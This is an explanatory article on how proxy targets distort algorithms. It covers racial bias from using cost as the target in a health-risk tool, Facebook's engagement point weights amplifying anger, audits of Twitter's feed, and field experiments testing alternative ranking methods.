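Many US health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported that one of the most widely used tools underestimated how sick Black patients were.

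The tool uses a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient will cost the following year. It doesn't use race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the program, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

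The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and worse treatment by doctors, which reduces trust. All the patients were insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap.

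Suppose two patients are equally sick. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other has no car, misses appointments and costs $10,000. A perfect forecast of cost ranks the first patient higher, so the patient who already gets more care is also more likely to get the extra help. Improving the forecast wouldn't fix this, because the error is in choosing cost as the target.

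### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
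| Avoidable cost | 18.7% of avoidable costs would fall in the group chosen by total cost; this model finds 14.2% of total costs | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The avoidable-cost model did better on its own target, with 21.5% of avoidable costs in its top group. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the target changed from total cost to chronic conditions. A designer who checked only overall accuracy might have missed how much the choice of target mattered, because all three models found expensive, sick patients.

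In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the program's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so a real score would probably raise the share less.

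Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled in the program. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

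This test used existing records, so it can't show whether patients became healthier. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The sickest patients may not be the ones the program helps most, but health systems assume they are because estimating how much each patient would benefit is much harder than predicting who will be ill.

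### Why social media companies rank by engagement

Social media companies have to choose which posts to show each user. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts Twitter's output at about 400 million posts a day, of which each user reads a few hundred. The companies earn money from advertising, so they want people to keep using the platform, but a program can't choose the next post from a goal as vague as "keep people entertained". The companies therefore predict engagement, meaning actions such as liking, commenting, sharing and watching.

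Engagement data are plentiful and easy to collect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recorded 84 million engagement events in a six-month study of about 9,400 people. By contrast, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, collected 63,708 answers to their main survey question from users of a large platform in 18 countries. Engagement also reflects real choices. Watching a video takes time, whereas people can easily say in a survey that they want more serious news and then skip it.

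But people also click on things they dislike or later regret, and a ranking program can't distinguish these clicks from the others unless its designers give it more information.

### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the new goal was "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Facebook also had a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

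Facebook measured meaningful interaction with points:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or event reply | 30 |

It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Hagey and Horwitz say these points measured the change's success. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the ranking program itself counted an emoji reaction as five likes and a reply as up to 30.

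In simplified form, such a program multiplies the chance of each action by its points and adds up the results. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. An insulting political post has a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a long comment, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.12. The political post ranks higher even though the user is much less likely to like it.

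The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. The decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told Facebook's researchers in 2018 that their feeds had become worse. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

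Facebook staff who were trying to correct the meaningful social interactions (MSI) score proposed reducing the weight on posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for political and health information in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but with a condition, according to an internal memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

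#### The angry reaction

Facebook at first gave all its emoji reactions the same weight, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out in criticising coverage that focused on anger. Merrill and Oremus report how the weights, measured in likes, changed.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news. The program that ranked the feed still responded to these reactions by showing people more posts of the same kind, although Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something.

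After Facebook cut the weight on the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook changed other weights as part of the same effort, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the feed can't isolate the effect of this change. In the example above, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the insulting post's score only to 0.92, still well above the photo's. The weight on comments would have to fall below 9 for the photo to rank higher.

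Facebook's attempts to demote harmful posts had another flaw. The program could halve a post's score, which was enough for an average post with a few hundred points. But scores had no upper limit, and the few posts that reached a billion points stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

These accounts rely on leaked documents, which are good evidence of what Facebook's staff found and proposed, but weaker evidence that the ranking made society angrier. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. In experiments that Stray and colleagues review, reducing reshares on Facebook or showing posts in chronological order had no detectable effect on users' polarisation.

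### When people learn the score

A publisher can change what it posts to score higher, unlike a patient waiting for lungs, who can't change blood type to get them sooner. People who depend on a score learn what it rewards and supply more of it, even when its designers keep the weights secret. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, although the people involved may do it reluctantly.

Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Political parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. These people had an interest in blaming Facebook, but their complaints came from several countries and were consistent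 with what the formula rewarded.

The Polish figures show how much a party can add to a ranking's effect by adapting to it. Suppose the ranking gives a negative post twice as many views as a positive one. If half the party's posts are negative, those posts get 67% of its views. Once the party makes 80% of its posts negative, they get 89%.

A company can easily miss how publishers respond to a new feed formula. Platforms usually test a formula by giving it to a small, random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This reliably estimates how the formula changes what those users see and do. But publishers write for the whole platform, so they have little reason to change their posts during the test. They adapt only after the company gives the formula to everyone, and by then the company has no comparison group.

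Ordinary users also exploited the formula. Single-character comments each counted as 15 likes, so people posted them to push content up the feed until Facebook stopped counting them. No similar filter would remove a party's sincere but deliberately harsh attack.

Adaptation can also help, because publishers who learn that a score rewards something people want will produce more of it. A planned experiment in the AEA RCT Registry would run several randomised versions of a news feed in parallel, so that each develops its own feedback between ranking and attention. This can measure effects that an ordinary test of individual users misses.

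### Comparing Twitter's feed with what users wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's engagement ranking from before the company renamed itself X. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked users what each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

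The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means that the engagement feed scored higher.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | 0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

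Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked feed overall, so engagement had some value as a proxy. For political tweets, however, they preferred the feed that wasn't ranked by engagement. Twitter had found in its own experiments that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform.

Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people can't explain these results. But the audit covers one moment, so it can't show whether the feed had a lasting effect on anyone's opinions. Users also had to judge every tweet, whereas they would normally scroll past many. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

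#### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each user had judged. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed.

It also showed readers fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may want a feed that is pleasant but leaves them with a one-sided picture of politics. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, so the exercise can't show what a platform would find among millions,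 such as civil posts from political opponents.

#### Which actions reflect people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared 715 US users' stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

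Likes and reposts generally matched people's values, but replies matched them less well, probably because people reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A platform might therefore improve its feed by changing how much weight it gives each kind of engagement. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on users' own actions came from only 149 people.

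### Testing other ways to rank

Facebook still relies heavily on engagement. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook ranks short videos. It lists ten important predictions, including how long a person will watch a video, whether they will finish it and whether they will like it. Two of the ten concern explicit complaints, namely hiding a video or asking to see less like it. Meta says it ranks videos by their predicted value to the user, but the page doesn't give the weight of each prediction.

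Meta also uses survey answers to rank Facebook Reels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests. Because few people answer, Meta trains a small model to predict the answers from the main system's engagement predictions and other data. Videos with high predicted ratings move up modestly, and those with low ones move down.

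When Meta's earlier rules classified a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The large randomized test is good evidence that the model changed what users did and how they rated videos. The improvement in ratings is less surprising, since Meta trained the model to predict them. A video can also match someone's interests without being worth watching.

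The wording of the survey therefore matters as much as the choice to use one. Bakhshi and colleagues, who work at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. The answers were better than engagement or other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day. Using the answers in the ranking improved engagement and retention in a 14-day test. But this question measures what the company wants, and someone who feels unable to stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing they watched less.

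#### A field experiment on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested alternatives without the platforms' help. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and installed a browser extension that could change their feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a control group kept the normal feeds and everyone else got one of five new rankings. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or appealed to both parties, and the last added news from a range of reliable sources.

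The table shows the average effect of all five.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Political polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between feelings towards own and other party, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |

The rise in time on X suggests that a company's existing ranking may not be the best one even for engagement. The effect on polarisation was small, and there was no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Random assignment makes it likely that the rankings caused the changes, but the extension didn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. The experiment also couldn't measure how publishers would adapt if a whole platform adopted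 one of these rankings. Stray and colleagues expect that this would increase the benefit.

The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened users' experiences by 0.068. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and outrage down reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042, and did not significantly worsen users' experiences.
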